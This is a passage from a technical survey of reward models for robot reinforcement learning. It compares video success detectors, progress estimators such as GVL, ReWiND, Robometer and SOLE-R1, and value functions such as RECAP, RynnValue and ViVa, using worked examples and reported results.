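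Google's *Video understanding* guide shows how to ask ER 2 for the time at which a task was completed, or for an empty value if it never was. The answer can therefore be used to decide both whether to give a reward and when. Hansen and Xu report an accuracy of 91.3% for finding such moments, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. For a robot that acts ten times a second, that error is about ten steps. This is precise enough for a reward at the end of an attempt, but not for rewarding a particular action.

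Hansen and Xu do not report any policies trained on ER 2's verdicts. Lee and colleagues got their weak results with ER 1.5, two versions earlier, so those results are a poor guide to how ER 2 would perform.

ER 2 can also place a video in one of five progress brackets, from 0–20% to 80–100%. It chooses the right bracket 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The brackets cannot replace a success verdict, because the top one includes both a closed pot and a pot whose lid is still slightly crooked. They are more useful while the robot is still working, when the program has to check whether the attempt is making progress.

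## Estimating progress from video and language

Progress estimators score each frame of an attempt instead of placing the whole video in one of five brackets. Given an instruction and the frames so far, they usually return a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how much of the task is complete. This number can serve as a dense reward.

### The clock as a label

To train such a model, someone has to supply a progress label for every frame. People rarely do this by hand, because a successful demonstration offers a free substitute. If the video has $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label

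$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}.$$

A frame halfway through the video counts as the task being half done. This assumes that the demonstrator makes steady progress and that the video ends when the task does.

Suppose a demonstrator takes ten seconds to open a drawer: six to reach the handle, two to grip it and two to pull. When the pull begins, the label is 0.8 but the drawer is still shut. A model that learns this label will give a policy a reward of 0.8 for holding the handle without pulling. If another demonstrator reached the handle in one second but took the same four seconds to grip and pull, the label at the start of the pull would be 0.6, so the same scene would have two different labels.

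Recordings also tend to continue after the task is done. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, watched ten videos from each of their datasets and noted when the task was finished. They then set one finishing point for each dataset and labeled every frame after it 1. For most datasets this point was at 90% of the video or later, but for one it was 70%. A single point per dataset can't correct each video, so they did not use the most uneven datasets for progress labels.

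Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, tested how well a model can recover time-based labels from an image of the current state, sometimes with the first frame for comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on videos from 24 sources, using eleven frames from each video, labelled from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Fine-tuning reduced the average error from 0.378 to 0.302. If all eleven labels were equally common in the test, always answering 0.5 would give a lower average error of 0.273, but would come within 0.2 of the label slightly less often than the tuned model did (45% against 51%). The task is probably hard partly because the label depends on the demonstrator's pace as well as on the scene.

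### Scoring shuffled frames

Value-order correlation (VOC) measures whether a model's scores rise in the order of the frames. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, defined it as a rank correlation,

$$\text{VOC} = \text{rank-correlation}\big((v_1,\dots,v_T),\,(1,\dots,T)\big),$$

where $v_t$ is the score of frame $t$. A VOC of 1 means that the scores always rise, and −1 means that they always fall. Five frames with scores of 0, 20, 15, 60 and 100 have a VOC of 0.9, because only one neighbouring pair is out of order.

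The Robometer project uses the same name for a Pearson correlation, which also depends on how evenly the scores rise. Scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 have a rank correlation of 1 but a Pearson correlation of only 0.72, even though they could be accurate for a task in which almost all the progress comes at the end. Both versions can be misleading because a model whose scores rise on every video, including failures, would get a perfect result on successful ones.

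Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved much like that when it received frames in order. It tended to write steadily rising percentages whatever the video showed, and its VOC scores were similar for successful and failed attempts. Ma and colleagues suspect that it learned to rely on chronology from training on ordered video. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), therefore shuffles the frames. The model receives the instruction and 30 frames, and estimates the percentage of the task complete in each. It is told only which frame came first, because many videos would look just as plausible backwards. A program then puts the scores back in the original order.

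GVL does not train the VLM, but it must give the VLM the frames together. On recordings of Google's RT-1 robots, the average VOC was 0.74 with GVL and −0.08 when the model scored each frame separately. When the frames share a prompt, the VLM can use the other frames and the percentages it has already written to score each frame.

Results were weaker on harder tasks. Across 250 two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress, the median VOC was 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one other demonstration of the task, labeled with the correct progress percentages. Using videos of people doing the task as examples also helped.

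GVL can also detect failures, because failed attempts often contain repeated or irregular movements that make the original order hard to recover. Ma and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if its VOC was above 0.5. On six simulated tasks, this was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the VLM directly whether the attempt had succeeded. But a low VOC can also mean that the camera had a poor view. The average VOC was −0.01 on DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and the arm or the object was hidden in many of the low-scoring videos.

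The real-robot experiments used increases in the GVL score to give some actions in demonstrations more weight. Over seven tasks with ten trials each, the resulting policies scored 40.2 out of 70, counting partial successes, compared with 37.5 for ordinary imitation. The weighting lowered performance on two tasks, opening a drawer and removing gears, which had average VOCs of 0.09 and 0.19. In both, the overhead camera could not show progress clearly. GVL is also poorly suited to stirring and wiping, where the frames have no unique order.

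### Teaching a score to fall

When progress labels are based on time in successful videos, they only rise, so a model trained only on them has no examples of lost progress. If a robot drops a cup halfway through an attempt, the model may keep raising the score. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) created examples of lost progress by playing part of a successful video backwards. A video of a gripper picking up a cup then looks roughly like one of a gripper picking it up and dropping it.

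Suppose a demonstration has ten frames. The program picks frame 7 as the turning point and rewinds three frames, so the new video shows frames 1 to 7 followed by 6, 5 and 4. Its progress labels rise from 0.1 to 0.7 and then fall to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. This simulates a failure, so no one has to record or label a real one.

The model also has to learn that correct movements for the wrong task are not progress. For a matching video $o$, an unrelated video $o'$ and an instruction $z$, the first part of ReWiND's training loss is

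$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R(o_{1:t},z)-t/T\big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o'_{1:t},z)^2.$$

Here $R$ is the predicted progress. The first sum trains $R$ to track elapsed time in the matching video, and the second trains it to stay at 0 on the unrelated one. Another term does the same as the first for rewound videos.

ReWiND's network needs some information about order to tell pushing from pulling. But if every frame were marked with its position, the network could predict progress by counting frames. ReWiND therefore marks only the first frame's position, much as GVL identifies only the first frame. The network is small and uses image and language features from larger, frozen models. It was trained on about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own setting, plus roughly 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment.

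ReWiND's rewards improved pretrained policies on a real two-armed robot by a factor of five. However, a person, rather than the model, decided when an attempt had succeeded, and each success earned a bonus on top of the progress reward. A threshold on the progress score would not have worked, because the range of scores varied between unfamiliar tasks.

Rewinding a video produces only some kinds of failure. In a rewound video, a cup returns to the table along the path it took up, whereas a dropped cup falls and may roll away. Some rewound videos are physically impossible, such as water flowing back up into a jug. Zhang and colleagues argue that these do no harm because the robot will never produce them. Failures that rewinding cannot produce, such as picking up the wrong cup, are the greater concern.

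A model can also learn to estimate changes in progress directly. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) describes a model trained on 35 million samples from real robots, simulations and videos of people. The model compares a "before" view with an "after" view and predicts a signed step, or "hop". If the first view shows a plug beside its socket and the second shows it halfway in, the step is positive. Swapping the views makes it negative. The method adds up the steps to estimate total progress.

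This training covers losses of progress as thoroughly as gains. But small errors can add up. If the estimate for each of 30 steps is one percentage point too high, the total will be 30 points too high. Liang and colleagues point out that Robo-Dopamine also relies on a goal image and some fine-tuning for each task, so it needs more preparation than a model that works from the instruction alone.

Elapsed time is a less reliable measure of progress in long tasks, because some stages vary much more in length than others. Suppose one person flattens a shirt in 10 seconds and another in 40, and both then take 20 seconds to fold it. When the shirt is flat, the time-based label is 0.33 in the first video and 0.67 in the second. SARM (stage-aware reward modelling, 2025) avoids this by identifying the stage and then estimating progress within it. If flattening counts for the first half of the task,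 a flat shirt scores 0.5 in both videos.

A score built from stages can also drop for a clear reason, such as the shirt crumpling again and returning the task to the flattening stage. However, someone has to define the stages and mark where each one begins in the training videos. Within a stage, time-based labels are still accurate only if the work proceeds at a steady pace.

### Robometer: learning from failures without scoring them

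Most recordings of failed attempts have no progress labels, and it is often unclear what the labels should be. If a robot nearly inserts a plug and then drops it, a person might reasonably label its progress 0.1 or 0.7. It is much easier to say that a successful attempt at the same task was better. Robometer, released in March 2026, learns from these comparisons as well as from time-based labels.

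The model is based on a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters. During training, it receives an instruction and two videos. Each video has eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a sign of quality. A progress token follows each frame of the first video. The model's internal state at that token depends only on the instruction and the frames up to that point, so it can estimate progress without information from later frames. A preference token at the end has access to both videos.

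Small networks attached to these tokens produce three outputs, each with its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}.$$

The model outputs progress as probabilities over ten bins between 0 and 1. Training splits each time-based label between the two nearest bins. If their centres are at 0.35 and 0.45, for example, a label of 0.42 puts 30% of the weight on the lower bin and 70% on the upper. The reported progress is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities. Bins let the model represent two distinct possibilities. If it is unclear whether a grasp has held, the model can put half the probability near 0.3 and half near 0.8, although the reported progress will then be 0.55.

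The success output estimates at each frame whether the task is done. Unfinished frames are far more common than finished ones, so the loss gives the finished ones extra weight. The loss also leaves out frames shortly before completion, where it is often unclear whether the task is done.

The preference output estimates which of two videos better shows the instruction being carried out. A pair may consist of a success and a failure, two attempts with different human scores, videos of two different tasks, or an ordinary video and a rewound one. A failed attempt without a progress score contributes to training only through these comparisons.

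The training set has 1,059,370 recordings from people and 21 types of robot. The count includes separate camera views of the same attempt, so there are fewer distinct attempts. About 140,000 recordings come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated, so real failures are a small part of the data.

Liang and colleagues measured what each ingredient added, using recordings from six new scenes at three institutions. Kendall's τ in the table measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and fully successful attempts. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The last column is the average final score for successes minus the average for failures.

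| Training | VOC | Kendall's τ | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The model trained only on progress labels followed successful videos almost perfectly but gave failed ones nearly the same final score. Training with comparisons tripled the difference between successes and failures, even without any recorded failures, and adding recorded failures increased it by another third. Kendall's τ rose from 0.31 to 0.64, which would mean, if there were no ties, that the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 66% to 82%. In a separate test, removing rewound videos reduced the difference between successes and failures from 0.32 to 0.15.

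The pretrained VLM was just as important. A larger version of ReWiND's network, trained on the same data and comparisons, had a Kendall's τ of 0.01. Robo-Dopamine reached 0.45, although it ran without the goal image it was designed to use.

Robometer's scores also depend on the wording of the instruction. For a long task, the instruction "make coffee" produced scores that stalled and sometimes fell while the robot was doing the right thing. An instruction that described the steps produced steadily rising scores.

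Stalled or falling progress can also warn of failure. Liang and colleagues tested this on 100 attempts at seven tasks, flagging an attempt when its recent scores were clearly falling. Averaged over the tasks, this caught 77% of failures and correctly passed 70% of successes. For folding a towel, the figures were 54% and 56%, hardly better than guessing. Eight frames may also be too few to capture a brief event in a long attempt.

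### Robometer on a real arm

Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to train a Franka arm on a cluttered table. The base policy, a general-purpose robot policy called π0, stayed frozen. A smaller policy learned to steer π0 towards better movements by choosing the noise from which π0 generates them. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes.

For a task with one stage, the reward at each step was

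$$r_t=\hat p_t-1,$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the estimated progress. If the estimated probability of success rose above 0.6, the program ended the attempt and made the last reward $\hat p_t$ instead. With this formula, waiting at a progress of 0.8 costs 0.2 per step, so the policy gains nothing by holding the drawer handle until time runs out.

The one-stage task was to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on the table. Over 20 trials per condition, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter model. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm moved the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake.

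In the two-stage task, the arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. A VLM divided the task into two instructions beforehand, and Robometer determined when to switch from the first to the second. During the first stage, the program subtracted an extra 1 from the reward at every step, so reaching the second stage was always worthwhile. The success rate again started at 20% and rose to 70% with Robometer, but did not improve with RoboReward. π0 tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often counted that as a success.

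A person still had to put the bowl, corn and lid back after each attempt. The runs were also short. An attempt could last up to 240 steps on the one-stage task and 400 on the two-stage task, so 10,000 steps could include as few as about 42 attempts at the first and 25 at the second. Longer training gives a policy more chances to find errors in the reward. Even so, these results are stronger evidence than a ranking of recorded videos, because the policy learned from the model's scores as it practised.

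### SOLE-R1: a written reason for every frame

Robometer started from a policy that already succeeded in one attempt out of five. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which robots began with random movements and had no demonstrations, no success signal and no reward except the one from a video model.

SOLE-R1 is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. At each step it receives the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed, whether the change helps and what remains to be done, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100. The program limits this score to a set range and scales it to produce the reward. For example, if the gripper has moved closer to a can but not touched it, the explanation should mention that it is closer and the score should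 rise slightly.

The training data included 1.2 million such explanations from about 41,000 videos. For simulated videos, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into demonstrations, which produced missed grasps, dropped objects and recoveries. They scored progress by the distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal, so the scores did not depend on the demonstrator's pace. For real videos, they scored progress by elapsed time and reversed some segments, as ReWiND does. They first trained the model to reproduce the explanations and scores. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for scores close to the correct ones, because a single number has little influence on training when it follows a long explanation.

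For each model, the table shows how many of the 40 test tasks a policy trained using that model completed at least half the time.

| Source of the reward | Tasks with at least 50% success |
|---|---|
| SOLE-R1 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 |

Both general-purpose models have since had successors, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best VLMs of late 2026. Schroeder and colleagues tried several prompts for them and used the one that worked best, which showed only the current and previous images from an external camera. The policies trained with GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed while earning high scores. When policies trained with SOLE-R1 failed, their scores were usually low and gave them too little guidance. SOLE-R1 often missed brief events, such as the moment of first contact.

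Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND produced almost no success outside one simulated benchmark, where they exceeded 40% on four tasks. This doesn't contradict Robometer's results on the real arm, because a random policy spends most of its time in situations that look nothing like a demonstration, where a reward model has to detect very small improvements. A policy that already succeeds 20% of the time produces videos that look much more like demonstrations.

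Schroeder and colleagues also trained a version of SOLE-R1 without the simulated failures, using only expert videos and reversed segments. Policies trained with this version were much more likely to earn high scores without doing the task. Reversed video therefore seems a poor substitute for varied failures when a policy learns from scratch, though it helped Robometer's rankings a great deal. Removing the written explanations made the scores flatter and noisier.

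Six of the tasks used real Franka arms: picking up a can, touching a toy strawberry among other objects, pushing a can to a cube, opening a drawer, closing it, and inserting a pipe. In this simple setup, the arm took one action per second, kept its gripper at a fixed angle, and had 20 steps per attempt. Most of the workspaces were only 20 cm across. A person reset the scene after every attempt, and each model had only one training run per task. During evaluation, an attempt counted as successful if the arm met the goal at any moment, so lifting the can and then dropping it still counted.

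Generating the written explanations takes time. SOLE-R1 needed about one second per frame on an H100, compared with roughly nine for GPT-5 and eight for Gemini 3 Pro through their public services. Scoring ran in the background while the robot kept practising. Schroeder and colleagues stopped the SOLE-R1 runs after two hours, while runs with the other two models took up to five, even though those models scored only half the frames.

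### Choosing which attempts to imitate

Wu and colleagues made less demanding use of their progress scores on four real tasks. For each task, a policy trained on demonstrations made 60 attempts. The model scored up to ten frames from each attempt, half of them from near the end, and the average of the three highest scores was the attempt's overall score. The researchers duplicated the best attempts, cut others off shortly after their highest-scoring frame, and discarded the worst. The policy then learned by imitating what remained.

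They did this once with their fine-tuned model and once with the untuned Qwen3-VL, using the same attempts and prompts. The table shows successes in 60 trials.

| Task | Starting policy | Untuned Qwen3-VL | Large Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put toy giraffe in bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Stack can on cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull tissue from box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The fine-tuned model improved the policy on every task. The untuned model made it worse on two, cutting the success rate on the drawer task by more than half. On the tissue task, the untuned model did better, with 95.0% success against 88.3%. That four-trial difference could easily be chance, but fine-tuning brought no benefit there. A tissue coming out of a box is an obvious change, so an ordinary VLM may have been good enough to pick out the useful attempts. Wu and colleagues did not compare these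 policies with one trained on attempts selected by a person, so we don't know how much the model's remaining errors hurt the policy.

Using the progress scores as a reward during practice in simulation produced much smaller gains. Success rose from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 57.4% using Robometer and 60.7% using the simulator's own reward. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model lowered success to 53.4%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the order of the closest models could change if the experiment were repeated.

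## Value functions as a source of reward

A value function, unlike a progress estimate, depends on the policy that will continue the attempt. It can also supply rewards, because if the value rises after an action, the action was probably good.

### A dropped cup

Suppose a robot is carrying a plastic cup to a shelf and drops it on the table. The cup is almost back where it started, so progress falls from, say, 0.7 to 0.1. If the policy is good at picking up cups, the drop only delays it by a few seconds. Its chance of eventual success might slip from 95% to 93%, so its value hardly changes. For a policy that can't grasp a cup lying on its side, the chance might fall to 10%, although the scene and the lost progress are the same.

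Liang and colleagues allow for this in their benchmark. When a robot loses progress, they check only whether this kind of value moves in the right direction, not how far it moves.

Time matters as well as the chance of success. If every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, a model that predicts the number of steps remaining is a value function with the sign reversed.

### Steps to go

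In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on demonstrations to predict the demonstrator's next action and the number of steps remaining until the goal was reached. If a demonstration reaches its goal at step 60, the correct prediction at step 20 is 40. The model outputs a probability for each possible number of remaining steps, and the mean of this distribution, $d(o,g)$, is the prediction for observation $o$ and goal $g$.

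As with VIP, the reward for a step is the fall in the predicted distance to the goal, here counted in steps:

$$r_t = d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g).$$

The same number serves as a success detector. When $d$ drops to a small threshold, the program counts the attempt as a success and ends it. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this much more reliable than training the model to classify attempts as successes or failures.

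Suppose a robot has to push a blue block to a red one, and the threshold is 2 steps. The last column shows the sum of the current and later rewards, using the experiments' discount factor of 0.9.

| Step | What happens | Steps to go, before → after | Reward | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm moves behind the block | 12 → 9 | 3 | 9.1 |
| 2 | Arm pushes the block | 9 → 5 | 4 | 6.8 |
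| 3 | Block slips sideways | 5 → 8 | −3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | Arm gets behind it again | 8 → 3 | 5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | Block reaches the red one | 3 → 1 | 2 | 2.0 |

The final prediction is below the threshold, so the attempt ends as a success. The rewards add up to 11. A robot working at the demonstrators' average pace would receive about 1 per step, so this robot is faster.

The slip has a reward of −3 but a positive return, because the robot recovers at once. If the block had not slipped and the predictions had gone from 5 to 3 to 1, the return at step 3 would have been 3.8 instead of 3.1. Without discounting, it would have been 4 in both cases, so the slip and recovery lower the return only because of discounting.

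These predictions differ from progress, for example in a simulated task where one arm inserts a peg into a socket held by the other. The robot dropped the peg and picked it up again at an angle that made insertion impossible. The predicted number of steps stayed high even though the peg was back in the gripper. When the robot dropped the peg a second time, the predicted number fell because the robot could now grasp the peg properly.

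The cameras in that task could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore added a small bonus when the simulator registered success. A real robot would need a sensor or another camera to detect success.

### Practice on real robots

The real-robot tests used LanguageTable, where a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table. A frozen copy of the model supplied rewards and detected success while the policy trained. One person oversaw three or four robots, putting back fallen blocks and occasionally shuffling the others, but gave no labels.

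After imitating 20% of the available demonstrations, the policy succeeded in about 62% of attempts. About 20 hours of practice raised this to roughly 87%. A policy that started from 80% of the demonstrations had nearly the same success rates as the first, both before and after practice. There were only about 3% as many practice attempts as block-to-block demonstrations in the full dataset, so the attempts were far more useful than additional demonstrations.

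A harder test used a toy banana instead of the blocks. None of the robot demonstrations had included the banana. In eight hours on two robots, the success rate rose from about 63% to 85%. The banana tends to spin when pushed off-centre, and the policy learned to push it at the middle or the tips.

Pretraining the model on images and text together was important. In simulation, policies were worse when their rewards came from a model whose vision and language parts had been pretrained separately, even when that model had learned from four times as many demonstrations.

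Training for too long could lower the success rate again. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect the policy was over-optimising the reward but have not established the cause. Like Hartikainen and colleagues' distances, the predictions do not account for the risk of failure, because every training example comes from a recording that reached its goal.

### RECAP: learning from failures too

RECAP, the method used to train Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 policy, includes failures in the value function. In the version described by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward at step $t$ is

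$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step of a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant.

A value model then learns to predict the total reward from each moment to the end of the attempt. Suppose a robot making espresso typically has 1,000 steps left after grasping the portafilter, and $C_{\text{fail}}$ is 5,000. If 20% of attempts with a good grasp fail, the value after a good grasp is −1,000 − 0.2 × 5,000, or −2,000. If 60% of attempts with a bad grasp fail, the value after a bad grasp is −4,000, so the value falls as soon as the robot makes the bad grasp.

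Amin and colleagues rescaled the values for each task to lie between −1 and 0. They trained the model on the returns that the robots and demonstrators obtained. They found this approach simple and reliable, though in principle less efficient than methods that can estimate the value of a policy other than the one that produced the data.

The next calculation compares what happened with what the model expected. The advantage of an action is

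$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t),$$

with $N=50$ steps during practice on a task. If the value goes from −2,000 to −1,930 in 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 1,930 + 2,000 = 20, so the robot got 20 steps further ahead than expected. If it makes the bad grasp instead, the advantage is −2,050.

RECAP turns this number into a text label, "Advantage: positive" if it is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the robot runs, the program always gives the policy the positive label to steer it toward the better actions. An error in the value therefore matters only if it moves an action across the threshold.

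Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the new data got a positive label. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they used about 10%. When a person took over to correct the robot, the person's actions automatically got a positive label.

The table compares the final policies with policies that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations but had not practised. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

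| Task | Time limit | Attempts collected | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 2 rounds of 300, no corrections | Throughput up 50% |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
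| Assemble a box | 600 s | 2 rounds of 600, plus 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled |

The final success rate was above 90% on most of these tasks, but not on varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. In another test, a T-shirt counted as folded only if its collar faced up, and the robot succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of practice. The main text describes this practice as learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment.

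The T-shirts-and-shorts result is the clearest evidence for the value function, because no corrections contributed to it. But no comparison used the same attempts without a value function, so the value function's exact contribution is unknown. Two other learning methods that used the same attempts and advantages had much lower throughput, so the way RECAP uses the advantages also mattered.

People still supplied every success label. Raters scored each attempt on several measures of quality, and these scores were combined into one label. People also reset the scene and made the corrections. At 50 commands a second, a 200-second attempt has 10,000 steps, so the value model turns a single label into feedback on thousands of actions.

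RECAP collects a batch of attempts before each round of training. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) instead describes robots that learn while they practise precise movements, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw. *π0.7* (2026), published by the same company a month later, describes a general-purpose model that performs as well as fine-tuned specialists on a wide range of dexterous tasks. If that holds for new tasks, fewer of them will need their own practice and labelling.

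### RynnValue: seconds until completion

RECAP fits its value model to labelled attempts at each task. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one model for many robots and tasks, using about 3 million clips from robots, simulations and first-person videos of people. The model predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete, and its training labels come from the clips' timestamps.

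Counting the seconds left avoids one weakness of time-based progress labels. If two demonstrators reach for a drawer at different speeds but open it equally fast, they have the same number of seconds left when the pull begins.

The model receives eight frames at a time. To keep it from simply counting them, Huang and colleagues sampled frames at irregular intervals, often shuffled them, and prevented each prediction from using the others during training.

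RynnValue's average Kendall's τ was 0.704 on the Robometer developers' test of ranking attempts, compared with 0.655 for Robometer. RynnValue's score fell to 0.159 without shuffling and to 0.207 with evenly spaced frames. Both scores are below the 0.292 of a Robometer trained only on progress labels, so predicting seconds was not enough by itself to outperform that version.

Huang and colleagues then trained policies on a two-armed Franka robot. The reward was −1 per step until an operator marked the attempt a success, plus a bonus when the predicted time fell (a form of shaping). Other policies received either a bonus based on Robometer's progress estimate or no bonus. The table gives success rates over 20 trials after practice on the robot.

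| Task | RynnValue bonus | Robometer bonus | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put bread in a basket | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| Serve a steak with a spatula | 75% | 45% | 45% |
| Put a box in a drawer and close it | 70% | 65% | 40% |
| Move a box with both arms | 100% | 65% | 70% |
| Average | 72.5% | 52.5% | 48.8% |

RynnValue led to 16 more successes than Robometer over 80 trials, but only one more over the 20 trials of the drawer task. The drawer policy already succeeded half the time before this practice. Huang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the reward models receiving only views from outside the robot, which can't show clearly whether the grasp is secure or the box is lined up with the drawer.

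The same limitation caused more harm when RynnValue was used to remove poor segments from demonstrations. Imitating the remaining data raised average success over the four tasks from 35.0% to 42.5%, but success on the drawer task fell from 40% to zero, probably because the filter had removed useful segments.

In all the reinforcement learning experiments, operators decided when an attempt had succeeded, and RynnValue affected only the intermediate rewards. A prediction of time also ignores energy, safety and precision, which Huang and colleagues suggest adding.

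### ViVa: a video generator as a value model

Vision-language models learn mostly from still images. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViVa*, argue that this makes them poor at judging how a scene will change, so they instead built a value model from a video generator, Wan2.2. The model takes camera images and the robot's joint positions, and predicts the joint positions 50 steps later, along with a value. The values were less accurate when the model also had to predict future images.

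The training target again depends on a success label for each attempt. It is the fraction of the attempt still to come, plus 1 if the attempt fails. Lower is better, and halfway through an attempt the target is 0.5 for a success and 1.5 for a failure. The target starts near 1 for every success, however long the attempt takes, so unlike RECAP's target it does not favour faster attempts.

Lv and colleagues ran two rounds of RECAP with ViVa and two with a VLM-based value model they built to the π\*0.6 design. Both runs started from the Gigabrain-0 policy.

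| Task | Gigabrain-0, imitation only | RECAP with VLM | RECAP with ViVa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a shirt | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Pack a box | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Tidy a paper roll | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Average | 40.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |

ViVa did better on every task. The individual success rates are all multiples of 10%, which is consistent with ten trials per task. If so, the difference on the box task would be one success.

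The value models were also tested on recordings in which people had marked milestones and mistakes. On box packing, the VLM's values correlated more closely with the expected course of the task than ViVa's did (0.95 against 0.87). But the VLM's values moved in the right direction at only 51% of the mistakes, about chance, compared with 61% for ViVa. On shirt folding, ViVa's values moved in the right direction at every mistake, but the average change was only about 1%, which a noisy learning algorithm could easily miss.

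### When the value is wrong

A value function reflects the skill of whoever produced its training data. If human demonstrators can pick up a fallen cup in two seconds, a model trained on their recordings will lower its value estimate only slightly when a cup is dropped, even for a robot that usually fails to pick it up, so the reward will do little to discourage dropping cups. RynnValue has this weakness because its predictions depend on the speed and skill of the people and robots in its training clips. RECAP reduces the problem by adding the robot's own attempts, but its data still include demonstrations and attempts by earlier policies.

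The value also becomes outdated as the policy improves. Suppose the robot used to succeed in 30% of attempts after grasping a cup sideways, and practice has raised this to 90%. A value function fitted to the old attempts will still give a negative advantage to actions that lead to a sideways grasp, so the policy will learn to avoid a grasp that now usually works.

Amin and colleagues refit the value model after each batch, starting from the pretrained version each time because this helped prevent drift over several rounds. Other methods in Liang and colleagues' survey update the value while the policy trains. Ghasemipour and colleagues kept their value function frozen, so it continued to measure the policy against the original demonstrators.

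Refitting cannot correct wrong success labels. Suppose ten attempts pass through similar states and five succeed. If a rater marks one of the failures as a success, the value model learns a success rate of 60% instead of 50%. Occasional mistakes tend to average out over many attempts, but consistent ones do not. If raters overlook collars that face down, the value will rise as the robot folds a shirt that way, and RECAP will label the actions that led there as positive. RECAP also labels every human correction as positive, so the policy will imitate poor corrections too.

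Errors are harder to catch when the same model supplies the reward and detects success. In the block-pushing example, if the prediction mistakenly dropped from 12 steps to 1, the robot would receive a reward of 11 and the attempt would end as a success. With RECAP or RynnValue, a person would still mark that attempt as a failure.

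## One reward at the end or guidance at every step

Progress estimates and value functions can supply a reward at every step, while a success detector supplies one only when the task is done. The single reward is hard to specify wrongly, because the designer only has to define success. But until the robot first succeeds, every attempt gets a reward of 0, which gives the learning algorithm no basis for ranking attempts. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a success signal at the end does not show whether the robot was making progress, standing still or undoing earlier work. A dense reward, given at every step, can distinguish better attempts from worse ones even before the first success, but a policy may be able to maximise it without finishing the task.

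### Waiting for the first success

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. The last column below is based on 30 seconds per attempt, including the reset.

| Success rate | Average attempts to first success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 50 minutes |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 83 hours |

Luck matters too. At a success rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 attempts all fail.

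A competent base policy moves a task up this table. The policies that Lee and colleagues trained on a real arm started with success rates of 5% and 10%. Even without improving, they would have succeeded about four and nine times over the 86 or more attempts in each run. Demonstrations also help because the learning algorithm can train on them directly, so the value function learns which states lead to a reward before the robot has reached any of them by itself. With HIL-SERL's binary reward, policies trained without demonstrations or corrections never succeeded on the three tasks tested.

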